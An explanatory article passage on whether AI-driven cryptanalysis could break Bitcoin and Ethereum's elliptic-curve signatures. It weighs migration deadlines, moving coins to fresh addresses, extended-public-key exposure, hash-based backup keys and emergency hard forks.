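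The public learned less from the American government's joint statement of 2 December than it would under Drake's proposal, because officials did not name the affected systems or publish anything that outsiders could check. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a faster migration, and that British and Australian agencies also urged one. Soghoian argues that people panicked because they lacked solid information, and that carrying out major upgrades in a panic is expensive. He also thinks that telling AI laboratories to stop researching cryptography will not work.

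### Which replacements would be safe

If quantum computers were the only threat, developers could choose either lattice-based or hash-based signatures, since nobody knows of an efficient quantum attack on the standard versions of either. A mathematical break of ECDSA would leave them less sure that both were safe. If the method worked only on curves of about 256 bits, a larger curve might be secure for a while, though it would add little protection against a quantum computer. If the break came from a general ability of AI systems to find algebraic structure, they could break lattice-based signatures too.

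AI-assisted mathematics has already damaged one signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme. Anthropic's then unreleased model Claude Mythos produced the attack, which Anthropic published in July. HAWK is not one of NIST's finished standards, and the attack doesn't show that ML-DSA is weak.

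This possibility reopens the question of whether to require two signatures on each message, one old and one new, so that a forger has to break both schemes. In April, Valsorda rejected this for most uses because it takes time, adds complexity, and helps only if ordinary computers can break ML-DSA before a quantum computer arrives. Drake's warning makes that scenario more plausible, but it also makes ECDSA a poor choice to pair with ML-DSA, because the same advances might break both. A hash-based signature would be better. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes more broadly that readiness depends more on being able to change algorithms than on trusting any one of them.

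### When a migration is late

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for deciding when to start a migration. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until a break. If x + y is greater than z, the migration is already late. The rule includes x because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them after the break.

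Signatures on a public ledger don't keep data secret, so x, the time data must stay secret, drops out. A payment recorded before the break stays genuine, and only forgeries made afterwards matter. The migration is late if y, the time it takes, is longer than z, the time until the break.

Finishing in December 2029 would take 38 months from October 2026, and finishing in December 2028 would take 26. The dates in the table are assumptions for the example.

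| Assumed date of the break | Months left | Finish in December 2029 | Finish in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027, one reading of Drake's worst case | 6 | 32 months late | 20 months late |
| December 2027, within his later window | 14 | 24 months late | 12 months late |
| December 2028, the end of that window | 26 | 12 months late | no margin |
| January 2030, the Ethereum Foundation's planning date for Q-Day | 39 | 1 month to spare | 13 months to spare |
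| January 2032, near Drake's even odds for Q-Day | 63 | 25 months to spare | 37 months to spare |

Keeping the method secret would lengthen z. If a laboratory announced a break in April 2028 and nobody else found the method for nine months, attackers would have it in January 2029, a month after the earlier finish date and eleven months before the later one. The rule also treats migration as all or nothing, but some accounts become safe before others, and coins whose owners have died or lost their keys may never move.

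Finishing a year earlier helps only if the break comes between December 2028 and December 2029. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 100, and a break in that year would cost holders $100 billion. Finishing earlier would then be worth $1 billion on average, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. But if the hurry raised the chance of an equally costly flaw in the new code by more than one percentage point, holders would be better off with the later date.

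Preparation is easier to justify because writing and testing code puts nobody's coins at risk. If it cost $100 million and would prevent the same $100 billion loss, it would pay for itself at a probability of 1 in 1,000. Preparation also reduces y, because a network with finished code can switch much faster when evidence of a break appears.

### The case against hurrying

a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains*, an essay from the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sets out the argument for a slower migration. Its starting point is the missing x in Mosca's rule. Encryption needs replacing early, but old signatures cannot become forgeries later, so a network loses nothing by waiting as long as it finishes before the break. Meanwhile engineers can fix bugs and cryptographers can weed out weak schemes.

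Flaws in some schemes have taken years to find. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, and SIKE were both leading candidates well into NIST's selection process when researchers broke them on ordinary computers. A blockchain that had adopted Rainbow early to guard against future quantum computers would have been vulnerable to ordinary ones already in use.

A signature scheme can also be mathematically sound but implemented insecurely. ML-DSA produces more sensitive intermediate values than ECDSA, and programmers have to protect them all. Researchers have recovered secret keys from implementations of Falcon, which NIST calls FN-DSA, by observing side effects of the computation. But Valsorda, who writes such code for a living, finds ML-DSA much easier to implement securely than the older schemes and expects very few bugs. His assessment doesn't necessarily apply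 to the newer tools a blockchain needs, such as those that combine many post-quantum signatures into one short proof. In December 2025, a16z crypto called that approach promising but still at an early stage.

Changing keys is also risky. Holders have to create a new key, back it up and send their coins to the right address, and a mistake can be permanent. A deadline would make millions of people do this at around the same time and give thieves a good pretext to send out fake wallet software. Guillemet warned that rushing into untested cryptography could do more harm than the threat itself.

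The most direct objection to Drake's warning is that an unquantified risk can justify any deadline. In the example above, a 10 per cent chance of a break in 2029 would make the earlier finish worth $10 billion, and a 0.1 per cent chance would make it worth $100 million. Nobody has a sound method for choosing between these probabilities. Valsorda argued in April that the people responsible for users' safety should ask whether they were certain that no capable quantum computer would exist in 2030. He could cite specialists, falling estimates of the resources an attack would need, and improving machines. Nobody can be certain that mathematicians or AI systems won't break ECDSA by 2028, or by next month, so the same question would support either date. It would also count against every replacement, because nobody can rule out a break of ML-DSA either.

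Drake's supporters can answer that part of the argument for waiting depends on how a quantum attack would unfold. a16z crypto expected the first attacks to be slow, expensive and aimed at one valuable key at a time, and judged from public progress that a capable machine was highly unlikely before 2030. A mathematical break might not have those limits and might come sooner. In the same essay, a16z crypto urged Bitcoin's developers to begin planning immediately, since they would need years to agree on a change and move the coins. Its objections are therefore reasons to be careful about when a network switches over, but give little reason to delay writing and testing the code.

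## Bunker mode: moving coins to fresh addresses

Holders can't replace ECDSA on their own, but they can move their coins to a fresh address, which hides the public key that an attack needs. In Drake's bunker mode, holders across the industry would do this before a break happens. Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, quotes Drake's post asking for "a controlled mass migration of assets to fresh addresses".

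A holder creates a new key, sends the coins to its address and then avoids signing anything with that key for as long as possible. When the holder has to sign, for example to make a payment, they move the rest of the balance to another fresh address. According to Wise, both transfers should ideally land in the same block. Drake named Binance, Robinhood and Tether among the large holders that should go first. One key at a big exchange can control billions of dollars, so a few transfers there would protect a lot of money. Drake thought a rushed migration would do more harm than good.

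Little of this was new to Bitcoin users. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, had recommended in 2008 using a new key pair for every transaction to protect privacy. Juan Galt, who writes for *Bitcoin Magazine*, joked, "Only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'". Most Bitcoin wallets automatically produce a new address for each payment, while an Ethereum user typically keeps one account for years, so following the advice is a much bigger change for Ethereum users.

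By 3 December Drake was more urgent about the biggest holders. Basis Desk reports that he wanted Binance to empty two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP" and gave custodians eight to twelve weeks, until late January to late February 2027. He saw no need for individuals with less than $10 million to act. On 5 December Binance announced that it would divide its offline reserves among new addresses whose public keys had never appeared on a blockchain. *바이낸스, 콜드월렛 자산 새 주소로 나눠 옮긴다…양자 저항 아닌 임시 보호책* (채, 2026) describes this as temporary protection, not quantum resistance.

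Dividing the reserves also limits how much a thief could steal by breaking one key. Binance plans to update its proof of reserves, the evidence that it holds its customers' coins, after the move. It will have to take care, because signing a message with an address's key, a common way to prove control of the address, would reveal the public key Binance had just hidden. The transfers themselves are a safer proof, because anyone can see the coins leave addresses already known to belong to the exchange.

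### Why a hash gives the attacker nothing to work on

The rho method and Shor's algorithm both start from the public key Q, and so would any new method for discrete logarithms. A fresh address reveals only a hash of Q. Hashing destroys the relation between Q and the curve, so an attacker cannot get anything meaningful by multiplying the hash or adding it to G.

The attacker could still guess private keys and check each against the address, but a method for discrete logarithms wouldn't speed this up, because the attacker already knows the private key behind every guess. The attacker could instead search for a public key that hashes to the address, then use the new method to find its private key. About 2^96 public keys share each 160-bit address and any of them would work, but finding one still takes about 2^160 attempts. Even an instant method for elliptic curves wouldn't reduce the number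 of attempts needed.

A thief willing to steal anyone's coins could search for a match with many addresses at once. With a billion targets (about 2^30), he would need roughly 2^130 attempts to match one. That is still more than the 2^128 steps that today's best attack needs against an exposed public key.

### When each kind of address shows its key

On Bitcoin, when a public key becomes visible depends on the format in which the sender locked the coins. In the oldest format, pay-to-public-key, the ledger contains the full public key from the moment the coins arrive. Miners received most of their rewards this way in Bitcoin's first years. Later formats record a hash of the key instead, and the owner supplies the key when spending. EconoTimes' *Binance Explains Why Some Bitcoin Addresses Face Quantum Risk* gives the exchange's account of this difference.

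Taproot, which Bitcoin adopted in 2021, went back to showing the public key instead of a hash of it. Its designers argued in the specification that a hash offered very weak protection at best, because the key is visible while a payment waits for confirmation and because so much of the supply was exposed anyway. Using the key directly also saved space. That was a reasonable trade for engineers who expected any break to be distant and total. It looks worse if the first attacks take days per key, since a hash would then have protected every coin whose owner didn't move it. Bitcoin developers have since proposed a new output type that would hide the key again.

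| Where the coins are | What the ledger shows on arrival | When the public key appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, pay-to-public-key | the public key | at once |
| Bitcoin, hashed key (starts with 1, or a short address with bc1q) | a hash of the key | at the first spend |
| Bitcoin, hashed script (starts with 3, or a long address with bc1q) | a hash of the spending conditions | at the first spend |
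| Bitcoin, Taproot (starts with bc1p) | a public key | at once |
| Ethereum, ordinary account | a hash of the key | at the first signature |

A hashed script often lists several keys and requires only some of them to sign, such as two out of three. The spender has to publish the whole script, which also reveals any key that did not sign.

Once the public key of a hashed address is revealed, any coins that remain there or arrive later have no more protection than coins in the oldest format. Owners can easily leave coins exposed this way because a Bitcoin wallet treats each deposit as a separate coin and spends it whole. If the owner pays 1 bitcoin out of a deposit of 5, the wallet sends the other 4 back to the owner as change, normally at a new address. But if the old address had received two deposits and the wallet spent only one, the other remains at the old address, whose key is now public.

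Ethereum accounts hold a balance instead of separate coins, so whatever a payment doesn't spend stays at the old address. The owner has to sign another transaction to move it, and someone who also holds tokens may have to sign one for each kind. The first signature reveals the account's public key, so anything still in the account is exposed until it is moved. Newer wallet features can shorten that exposure by bundling several of these steps into one transaction. Staked coins, loans and administrative rights can be harder to move because a contract may list the old address as their owner.

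An address that looks fresh on one network can also have been exposed on another. Many networks copy Ethereum's account system, and people use the same address on all of them, so a single signature on any of these networks reveals the public key on Ethereum too. Bitcoin holders exposed their keys in the same way if they spent the matching coins in 2017 on Bitcoin Cash, a network that split off with a copy of Bitcoin's ledger. Signing a message, for example to log in to an Ethereum application, also reveals the public key, but only to those who receive the message unless somebody publishes it.

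### One holder's migration

Suppose a holder has 10 bitcoin in three places: 2 at a hashed address she has spent from before, 3 at a Taproot address she has never spent from, and 5 at a hashed address that has only received coins. The first address's public key became visible when she first spent from it, and the Taproot address's key became visible when the coins arrived. Her wallet may correctly describe the Taproot address as unused, but that doesn't mean its key is hidden.

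She creates two new hashed addresses and moves the coins from her two exposed addresses into them, using separate transactions so that nobody can link the two. Signing reveals nothing new, because both public keys were already visible. She leaves the 5 bitcoin where they are, since moving them would expose a hidden public key for ten minutes or more without any benefit.

Later she pays somebody 1 bitcoin out of the 5. The wallet sends the remaining 4 to a third new address in the same transaction, so once the ledger records the payment, the key she revealed controls no money. The table ignores fees.

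| Address | Before | After migrating | After paying 1 bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused, hashed | 2, exposed | empty | empty |
| Taproot | 3, exposed | empty | empty |
| Unused, hashed | 5, hidden | 5, hidden | empty |
| New, from the reused address | – | 2, hidden | 2, hidden |
| New, from the Taproot address | – | 3, hidden | 3, hidden |
| New, for the change | – | – | 4, hidden |

She can undo the work without noticing. Many wallets now offer Taproot addresses by default, so she has to check that her new addresses don't begin with bc1p. Friends or employers who saved the old address may keep paying into it. She also shouldn't test her backup by spending from the new address, as careful holders often do. She can instead restore the backup on a second device and check that it produces the same address, which needs no signature.

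### How many bitcoin are exposed

Glassnode, a firm that analyses blockchain data, counted 6.26 million bitcoin behind exposed public keys in October 2026, over 31 per cent of the supply. At the 3 December price of about $56,000, they were worth about $350 billion. About 4.33 million were exposed because of address reuse, and 1.94 million because of the address format. The total is a little below the Coinbase advisory board's count.

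More than two thirds of the exposure therefore comes from habits that holders can change without anyone's permission. Exchanges contribute by keeping their offline reserves, known as cold storage, at a few addresses that they pay into and out of for years. They also give each customer a deposit address and empty it periodically, which reveals its public key, and the customer's next deposit goes to the same address. This is a good argument for Drake's order of work, because a custodian that has prepared properly can protect many customers' coins in an afternoon of signing.

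Most of the coins exposed by their format are beyond help. Roughly 1.7 million sit in pay-to-public-key outputs, and nearly all of these have not moved for some fifteen years. Another half a million or so are at reused addresses that are also inactive. If none of these coins move, even a perfect migration would protect only about 4 million of the exposed coins.

According to Wise, Drake was grateful that Satoshi's large, public holdings would shelter smaller investors in the first wave of thefts. They would give less shelter than their size suggests, because most of these coins are in lots of 50, each with its own key and worth about $2.8 million at the December price. A thief who needed a week for every key would start with an exchange address that held thousands of bitcoin and would reach the 50-coin lots only after everything larger. The old coins would therefore shelter somebody with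 5 bitcoin at an exposed address, but not somebody with 500.

Drake's $10 million threshold follows the same logic. At one key a week, a thief breaks 52 in a year, and a moderately wealthy person is far down the list of targets. But the rho method needs less computation per key when an attacker works on many keys together. If a new method did too, the same year of computing would break about 2,700 keys, and several thieves could be working at once. Small holders can reasonably wait for a while, but the threshold is based on a guess about how thieves would behave.

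### The key shows while a payment waits

A fresh address hides its public key only until the owner spends from it. Bankless' *5 quantum threat takeaways* points out that no careful wallet practice, including using fresh addresses, would help against an attacker who could recover the private key before the network confirmed the payment. The attacker would sign a competing payment to himself and offer a higher fee. Babbush and colleagues described a nine-minute quantum attack that poses this danger.

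Drake's October warning was about a slower attack. Torpey quotes him as defining a break as recovering a private key in about a week, on hardware such as a large cluster of graphics processors. Bitcoin adds about a thousand blocks in that time. Such an attacker could steal coins from an address whose public key has been visible for years, but would be too slow to intercept a payment that confirms in ten minutes or even a day.

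The gap is smaller than it sounds, though. The rho method divides well among machines, and if a new attack did too, a thief with a thousand such clusters could finish in about ten minutes. One cluster would also be enough if the method were a thousand times faster, which is a loss of only about 10 bits of security. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so its gap is about 50,000-fold, or nearly 16 bits. In 2016, a single attack on BN254 removed at least 28 bits.

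Holders can somewhat shorten the time between revealing a key and getting the payment into a block by paying a higher fee. They can also send the transaction privately to some miners, or to the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks, so that outsiders see the key only once the payment is in a block. The holder then has to trust that miner or firm, which sees the key first.

### Extended public keys

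Zach Herbert, who runs the hardware wallet maker Foundation, objected that many holders have already shared the public keys for their future addresses. A modern wallet derives all its addresses from one secret. It can also export an extended public key, or xpub, which lets other software derive those addresses but not spend from them. People give their xpubs to tax software, portfolio trackers and the servers that look up balances for phone wallets. Merchants use them to generate a new address for every customer.

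An xpub consists of a public key K and a second number c, called the chain code. The public key for address number i is

K_i = K + H(c, K, i)·G,

where H is a hash function. Anybody with the xpub can compute every K_i, so the hash in the address hides nothing from them. The matching private keys follow the same pattern: each is the parent private key plus H(c, K, i). An attacker who held the xpub and recovered one of the private keys could subtract that number, obtain the parent key and from it get all the others. A single successful attack would empty the whole account, however many fresh addresses the owner had spread the coins over.

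Herbert's objection is correct, and it applies to people who follow Drake's advice in the most natural way, by generating a new address in their existing wallet. The remedy is to move the coins to a new wallet, or to a new account within the old one, and never share its xpub. Wallets derive separate accounts by a different rule that includes the parent's private key in the hash, so one account's xpub can't be used to derive another account's keys. But the wallet software may send the new xpub to the company's server, so the owner has to either trust the company or run a node at home.

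No one knows how many coins are affected. Glassnode's count covers only keys visible on the ledger, so it misses those exposed only through an xpub in a tax firm's database. But a thief would first have to get hold of that database, whereas anyone can download the ledger.

### Validators and data commitments

Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of the blockchain company StarkWare, pointed out that moving to fresh addresses cannot protect Ethereum's validator BLS signatures or the KZG commitments to its data. Validators vote every few minutes, and nodes need their public keys to check the votes. A validator that switched to a fresh key after each signature would spend nearly all its time switching keys.

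A thief who recovered a validator's key could not simply take the stake, because nearly all validators can withdraw only to an address fixed in advance. But the thief could sign contradictory votes in the validator's name, and the network would destroy part of the stake as a penalty. With enough keys, an attacker could stop the network from settling payments or make it settle the wrong ones. KZG commitments depend on a secret number that the participants in a public ceremony created together and were supposed to destroy. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms on the curve these commitments use could recover the number from the ceremony's published points and use it to produce false proofs about data.

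Coin holders can't repair this, and Drake doesn't claim they can. Bunker mode can keep a thief from signing as the holder, which is useful if the ledger survives. Developers may well be able to keep the ledger going, since people would notice contradictory votes by thousands of validators and could agree on which history to keep. They would find it much harder to sort out millions of disputed payments, each with a valid signature. Bitcoin has neither validators nor KZG commitments, so the objection applies only to Ethereum and networks like it.

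### What the coins would be worth

Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the wallet company MetaMask, questioned what holders would save by moving their coins. If elliptic curves failed in general, the coins might be worthless even if thieves couldn't reach them. Thieves would be selling exposed bitcoin, up to 31 per cent of the supply, when few people wanted to buy. Even if every active holder had migrated, thieves could still take the roughly 2 million abandoned coins, worth more than $110 billion at the December price.

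A sudden, cheap break that many thieves could use would probably prove Monahan right, but a slow one might not. If breaking each key took a week on a large cluster, thefts would come one at a time, and the thieves would have reason not to ruin the price. Networks would be rushing to install new signatures, and migrated coins could keep much of their value. Widespread migration would also support the price by leaving less to steal and sell. A holder who migrates alone doesn't get that benefit, which is another reason for the custodians to go first.

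### Buterin's advice and the risk of moving

Vitalik Buterin thought moving coins to a fresh address was useful for those who could do it easily, but that nobody should rush. He spoke from experience, having lost more money to botched migrations than to hacks.

His point fits into a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that thieves would take the coins from their present address before the network offers something better, v the share of their value that coins would keep after the break, and q the chance of losing them in the move. Ignoring fees and effort, moving pays if

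p × v > q.

If p is 1 in 100 and v is 20 per cent, the holder should move the coins only when the chance of a fatal mistake is below 1 in 500. A custodian with rehearsed procedures, several signers and a few addresses holding very large balances can probably meet that standard. Its p is also higher than other people's, because thieves would target those addresses first. Somebody with an old hardware wallet and a backup phrase last checked years ago may not meet the standard. For a small balance, p could be a hundred times lower, and then even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake would be too high. Nobody knows p, so these numbers are only illustrations, but they show how Drake's instructions to Binance and Buterin's advice to everybody else can both be right.

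Monahan's worry affects v, the value the coins would keep after a break. If they would be worthless after any break, v is zero and no migration is worth even the smallest risk. If holders expect even a fifth of the value to survive, the case for migrating is fairly strong for the largest holders.

### Leaving the bunker

Drake acknowledged that holders could leave bunker mode safely only with post-AI cryptography, which neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum yet accepts for ordinary payments. When a network accepts it, the owner of a fresh address will have to move the coins to a new kind of key. Under today's rules, that move requires one last ECDSA signature, which exposes the public key while the network confirms the transaction. Haseeb Qureshi has argued for a different safeguard, a hash-based backup built into the network's rules.

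A fresh address therefore protects unmoved coins for as long as the hash function holds, even if elliptic curves fail completely, but coins being moved are safe only while an attack takes longer than a confirmation. If Drake's December guess of 85 security bits is right, that margin is still wide. The curve would have to lose another 25 bits before a large cluster of graphics processors could, in his view, break a key, and roughly 10 more before a thief with one such cluster could steal a Bitcoin payment before it confirms. A better method of attack could remove all of those bits at once. Holders who had migrated would then still have their coins, but they could not safely spend them until the network supported another way to prove ownership.

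## Recovery mode, and what critics and supporters agreed on

Haseeb Qureshi proposed a Cryptographic Recovery Mode, in which a user registers a hash-based backup key for an address while ECDSA still works. If ECDSA fails, validators accept only the backup key, so a thief who has computed the address's ECDSA private key can't use it to spend anything.

### Registering a backup key

Qureshi gave only an outline, but the basic steps follow from it. The wallet generates a hash-based key pair as a backup, then uses the ECDSA key to sign a message that ties the new public key to the address. The network records the link. Until an emergency, the user keeps paying from the same address with short ECDSA signatures, and tokens, loans and staked coins stay where they are. This avoids most of the dangers of moving coins. A user who loses the backup key can still spend normally as long as ECDSA remains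 secure.

Ethereum users can't set this up without a change to the network's rules. Since 2025 they have been able to attach code to an existing account, and that code could require a hash-based signature. But López points out in *Migration Strategies for EOAs under the Quantum Threat*, a post about ordinary Ethereum accounts, that the old ECDSA key remains the "root authority" as long as the network accepts it. A thief who had that key could remove the new check.

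Blocking ordinary ECDSA payments wouldn't be enough either, because many contracts check ECDSA signatures themselves. A token contract may let a holder sign a message that permits someone else to collect the tokens. A thief could forge that message and submit it from his own account, without sending a payment in the victim's name. Recovery mode would have to cover these checks too, or it would protect a user's ether but not their tokens.

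Registration also conflicts with bunker mode, since signing the message reveals the public key of a fresh address. *Post Quantum Recovery Of Hashed Addresses With No Confiscatory Risk* (2026), a July post on a Bitcoin developers' forum, describes a method that could avoid this. The owner signs a statement linking the old key to the new one and gets a timestamp proving that the statement existed before a set deadline. If the ledger holds only a hash of the statement, the public key stays hidden until the owner needs to use the statement. A single 32-byte hash could cover a million owners' statements, and each owner would keep about 640 bytes of extra data to prove that theirs was included. A thief who broke a key after the deadline could sign a similar statement but couldn't backdate it. But owners would have to store the statement as carefully as a key.

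Developers of Solana, another large blockchain, have scheduled something close to Qureshi's scheme. Solana addresses are themselves public keys, so users can't hide their keys by moving funds to a new address. According to Basis Desk's *Solana Sets Post-Quantum Roadmap for March 2027* (2026), the developers aim to let users register backup keys by 31 March 2027 under a choice of three signature schemes, two lattice-based and one hash-based. If somebody breaks one scheme, the network will reject its signatures and fall back on another of the user's registered keys. The hash-based option doesn't fit yet, because its signatures take 7,856 bytes and a Solana transaction can hold only 4,096.

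### Who would declare the emergency

Qureshi didn't say who would decide that ECDSA had failed. Ethereum's validators could vote on it, but a break that extended to their BLS signatures would let an attacker vote in their names. Developers could instead release software that switched to recovery mode and leave node operators to install it, which would take days at best. Announcing the date would also prompt thieves to steal as much as they could before ECDSA signatures stopped working.

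He didn't say what evidence would be enough, either. A large theft would be weak evidence, because thieves usually get keys by hacking a computer or deceiving its owner. Developers could create a more objective test by hashing a public phrase to pick a point on the curve, which would give them a public key whose private key nobody knows. Anyone who then signed an agreed message with the matching private key would prove they could compute discrete logarithms, and nodes could change modes automatically. A laboratory acting in good faith could raise the alarm this way without revealing its method, but a thief would keep quiet unless a reward exceeded what he could steal.

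A partial break would be harder to judge. At 85 security bits, Drake's guess in December, hardly anyone could forge a signature. An exchange might want recovery mode at that point, but someone with a small balance would see only larger signatures and higher fees. The network could let the holder of a registered account switch off its ECDSA key at any time, without anyone declaring an emergency, though someone would still have to decide for everyone else. López discusses a similar option for accounts with attached code.

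Qureshi's outline doesn't provide for owners who never registered a backup. If validators accept only backups, these owners are locked out, but if validators keep accepting ECDSA from unregistered accounts, thieves can empty those accounts. Under the stricter rule, if only 30 per cent of accounts had backups, a false alarm would freeze the other 70 per cent.

### Buterin's emergency fork

Vitalik Buterin's 2024 plan was designed for owners who had done nothing in advance. In *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, he imagines that thieves already have quantum computers and are using them. Ethereum would respond with a hard fork in four parts:

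1. Nodes discard every block after the first one in which large-scale theft is clear.
2. They stop accepting ordinary ECDSA transactions.
3. They accept transactions from smart contract wallets, whose owners can choose their own signature check, if the network doesn't do so already.
4. They let owners reclaim their accounts with a STARK, a kind of SNARK whose security rests on hash functions.

The STARK proves that the owner knows a secret x, that an approved hash calculation turns x into the private key k, and that k belongs to the address. For most people x would be the seed phrase, the 12 or 24 words they wrote down when they set up the wallet. The proof doesn't reveal x. It also commits to the new signature check the owner has chosen, so nobody who intercepts the proof can use it to install a different one.

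The method depends on how wallets create keys. Under BIP-32, the usual standard, a wallet hashes its seed into a master key and derives each account's key from that by further hashing. A thief who computes a discrete logarithm learns k, but would have to reverse the hashing to get from k back to x. Guessing the phrase is no easier, because twelve words contain 128 random bits and wallets normally put the phrase through 2,048 rounds of hashing. Trying every phrase would take about 2^139 rounds.

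Developers would have to choose carefully where the proof starts. Someone with an xpub and one private key can recover the parent key, so the fork would have to require proof of a secret from earlier in the derivation.

Others had similar ideas earlier. A doctoral student of the cryptographer Or Sattath replied to Buterin's post that the two of them had proposed using BIP-32 derivation for this purpose a year earlier, with a security analysis. *W-OTS+ up my sleeve*, a paper by David Chaum, Mario Larangeira and colleagues, describes a wallet that hides a hash-based backup key behind the ECDSA private key when it creates the account. The owner can then prove ownership even after the private key is public. This would provide a backup like Qureshi's without registration, but only for keys created this way.

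### Owners without a seed

Some programs pick a private key at random and save it in a file, without deriving it from a seed. Many custodians have several machines generate a key jointly so that no machine ever holds all of it, and these keys often have no seed either. Buterin's fork could therefore lock out some of the large holders Drake most wants to protect. It would also lock out people who kept a private key but lost the seed phrase. Solana has the same problem. Its developers have a way for owners to prove they know a seed, but they haven't yet explained how someone who imported a key without one would recover an account.

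The two schemes complement each other because registration works for all these keys, while the seed proof works for owners who never heard of registration. An exchange could register backups for its main addresses in a day. Somebody who bought a little ether in 2021 and forgot about it could recover the account years after the emergency if they still had the seed phrase.

The seed phrase would then become a target. Hardware wallets keep it on a small chip that probably couldn't compute a STARK in reasonable time, so owners might have to type the phrase into a computer. Thieves already send fake recovery pages that request seed phrases, and after an emergency fork, genuine wallet software would request them too.

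A fresh address wouldn't need a seed, because no thief can compute its private key. Nodes could accept a STARK proving knowledge of that key in place of a signature. Holders could then leave bunker mode without revealing the public key. However, nodes can't detect whether an owner has shared an xpub, and a thief who had the xpub could compute the private key and make the same proof.

### The fork after a classical break

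Buterin was writing about quantum computers, but the seed proof doesn't depend on how the thief obtained k. A thief who computed k with a classical method for discrete logarithms would still learn nothing about the seed. The proof would fail only if the new mathematics also broke the hash functions.

Discarding blocks is a poorer fit because, as someone objected in another reply to Buterin's post, nobody may be able to tell when the thefts began. If a quantum computer drained one exchange's wallet, people would naturally blame the exchange's security. That would be even more likely after a secret mathematical discovery, because no reports of a nearly finished machine would have made them suspicious.

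A slow attack would also make going back more disruptive. In Drake's example, breaking each key takes a week, so a thief with one cluster would steal from one address at a time, perhaps for months. Ethereum adds 7,200 blocks a day, so going back three months would cancel almost 650,000 blocks, including every honest payment in them, and more would accumulate while developers prepared the fork. People who had sold ether for dollars in that time would get the ether back and keep the dollars.

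Ethereum's developers have used a hard fork to reverse a theft once, in 2016, under much easier conditions. A thief had drained about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, but the contract's rules kept the money locked for weeks. The fork returned it without discarding any blocks. Even so, a minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

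Developers could keep the seed proofs and drop the rollback. The first victims would lose their money, but everyone else with a seed could regain control, and nobody would have to agree on when the thefts began. López treats the whole fork as a last resort with serious drawbacks, which developers should work on alongside a gradual migration. Buterin thought developers could start building the tools for it immediately.

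### What each person said

Qureshi first called Drake's warning "a very sober call", and within two days he was calling it "cryptographic doomerism", but he asked for protective measures both times. Someone can consistently think a break unlikely and still want a backup, although his change of tone made it easy for both sides to quote him. By early December he had moved back towards Drake's view. EconoTimes reports that he thought networks might have to stop using elliptic curves within months, and that the weakness might not be fatal but justified caution.

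Bitcoin specialists were generally harsher. Torpey reports that Adam Back, head of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, answered a request for comment with "fud-burger", from the acronym for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Rob Hamilton, who runs the custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, asked which part of the mathematics was failing. Yehuda Lindell of Coinbase said that hash functions had been broken more often than elliptic curves. His point weakens the case for any plan in which every backup depends on a hash, though the best-known failures were collisions rather than reversals.

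The table includes only what each person has said. A dash means that they made no clear statement on the point.

| Person | Danger from AI-driven mathematics | Moving coins to fresh addresses | Preparing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Drake | a break could come within months in the worst case; in December, AI had already found a better attack | plan it calmly, largest holders first | speed up Ethereum's move to post-AI cryptography |
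| Vitalik Buterin | take it seriously | useful where easy, but nobody should scramble | start building tools for an emergency fork (said in 2024, about quantum computers) |
| Haseeb Qureshi | "doomerism" in October; in December, the evidence leaned towards weakened curves | – | register hash-based backups |
| Yehuda Lindell | "no evidence whatsoever" of a break | – | – |
| Rob Hamilton | a "strict hypothetical", though not impossible | – | – |
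| Adam Back | "fud-burger" | – | – |
| Matthew Green | feared the loss of all public-key cryptography | – | – |
| Zach Herbert | – | doesn't hide keys whose xpub the owner has shared | – |
| Eli Ben-Sasson | – | can't protect validators' signatures or data commitments | – |
| Taylor Monahan | – | the coins saved might be worthless | – |
| Charles Guillemet | – | – | rushing into untested cryptography could do more harm than the threat |

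Drake, Buterin and Qureshi all wanted the networks to prepare. Lindell, Hamilton and Back attacked the evidence for the warning, but that doesn't show whether they were for or against a backup. *Coinbase Lays Out How It Thinks Bitcoin Should Prepare* (Torpey, 2026) describes a post of 13 October in which Coinbase, Lindell's employer, asked for "a comprehensive transition strategy" to protect Bitcoin from quantum computers. Lindell may well agree, but the post gives only the company's position.

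OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar position in December. In a joint statement, they played down the immediate danger but recommended faster migration, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. American agencies had given the same reassurance and advice a few days earlier, Matishak and Martin report.

### Why people who disagree about the danger can agree to prepare

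Quantum computers are the main reason to build the backup. Suppose two people both put the chance of a quantum break by 2032 at 30 per cent, but one gives a classical break no chance and the other gives it an independent 5 per cent chance. The first would put the chance that the network will need its backup keys at 30 per cent, and the second at 33.5 per cent. They could disagree about AI and still reach the same conclusion about whether to build the backup.

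The effort and risk are also small compared with the possible loss, because a registry of backup keys is a modest piece of software and using it endangers few coins.

Only this kind of protection requires owners to register early. Before a break, only the owner of an exposed key can sign the message that registers a backup. Afterward, a thief can sign one too, and nodes can't tell the two messages apart. An owner without a seed who misses the deadline therefore can't get this protection by registering later.

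If quantum computers were the only danger, developers could set that deadline well before any plausible machine. But someone could secretly find a mathematical attack before the deadline and register their own backup keys for accounts whose owners hadn't yet done so. Owners who had registered would be safe if the network let only the existing backup key authorise a change. That is a good reason to open registration soon, even for people who expect never to use a backup key.

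### Deadlines, costs, emergency powers and abandoned coins

People who agree on building a backup can still disagree about when to stop using ECDSA. Someone worried only about quantum computers can register a key this winter and keep signing with ECDSA for years, but anyone who believes Drake's December claims will want large accounts to switch much sooner, which means paying for larger signatures and relying on newer code.

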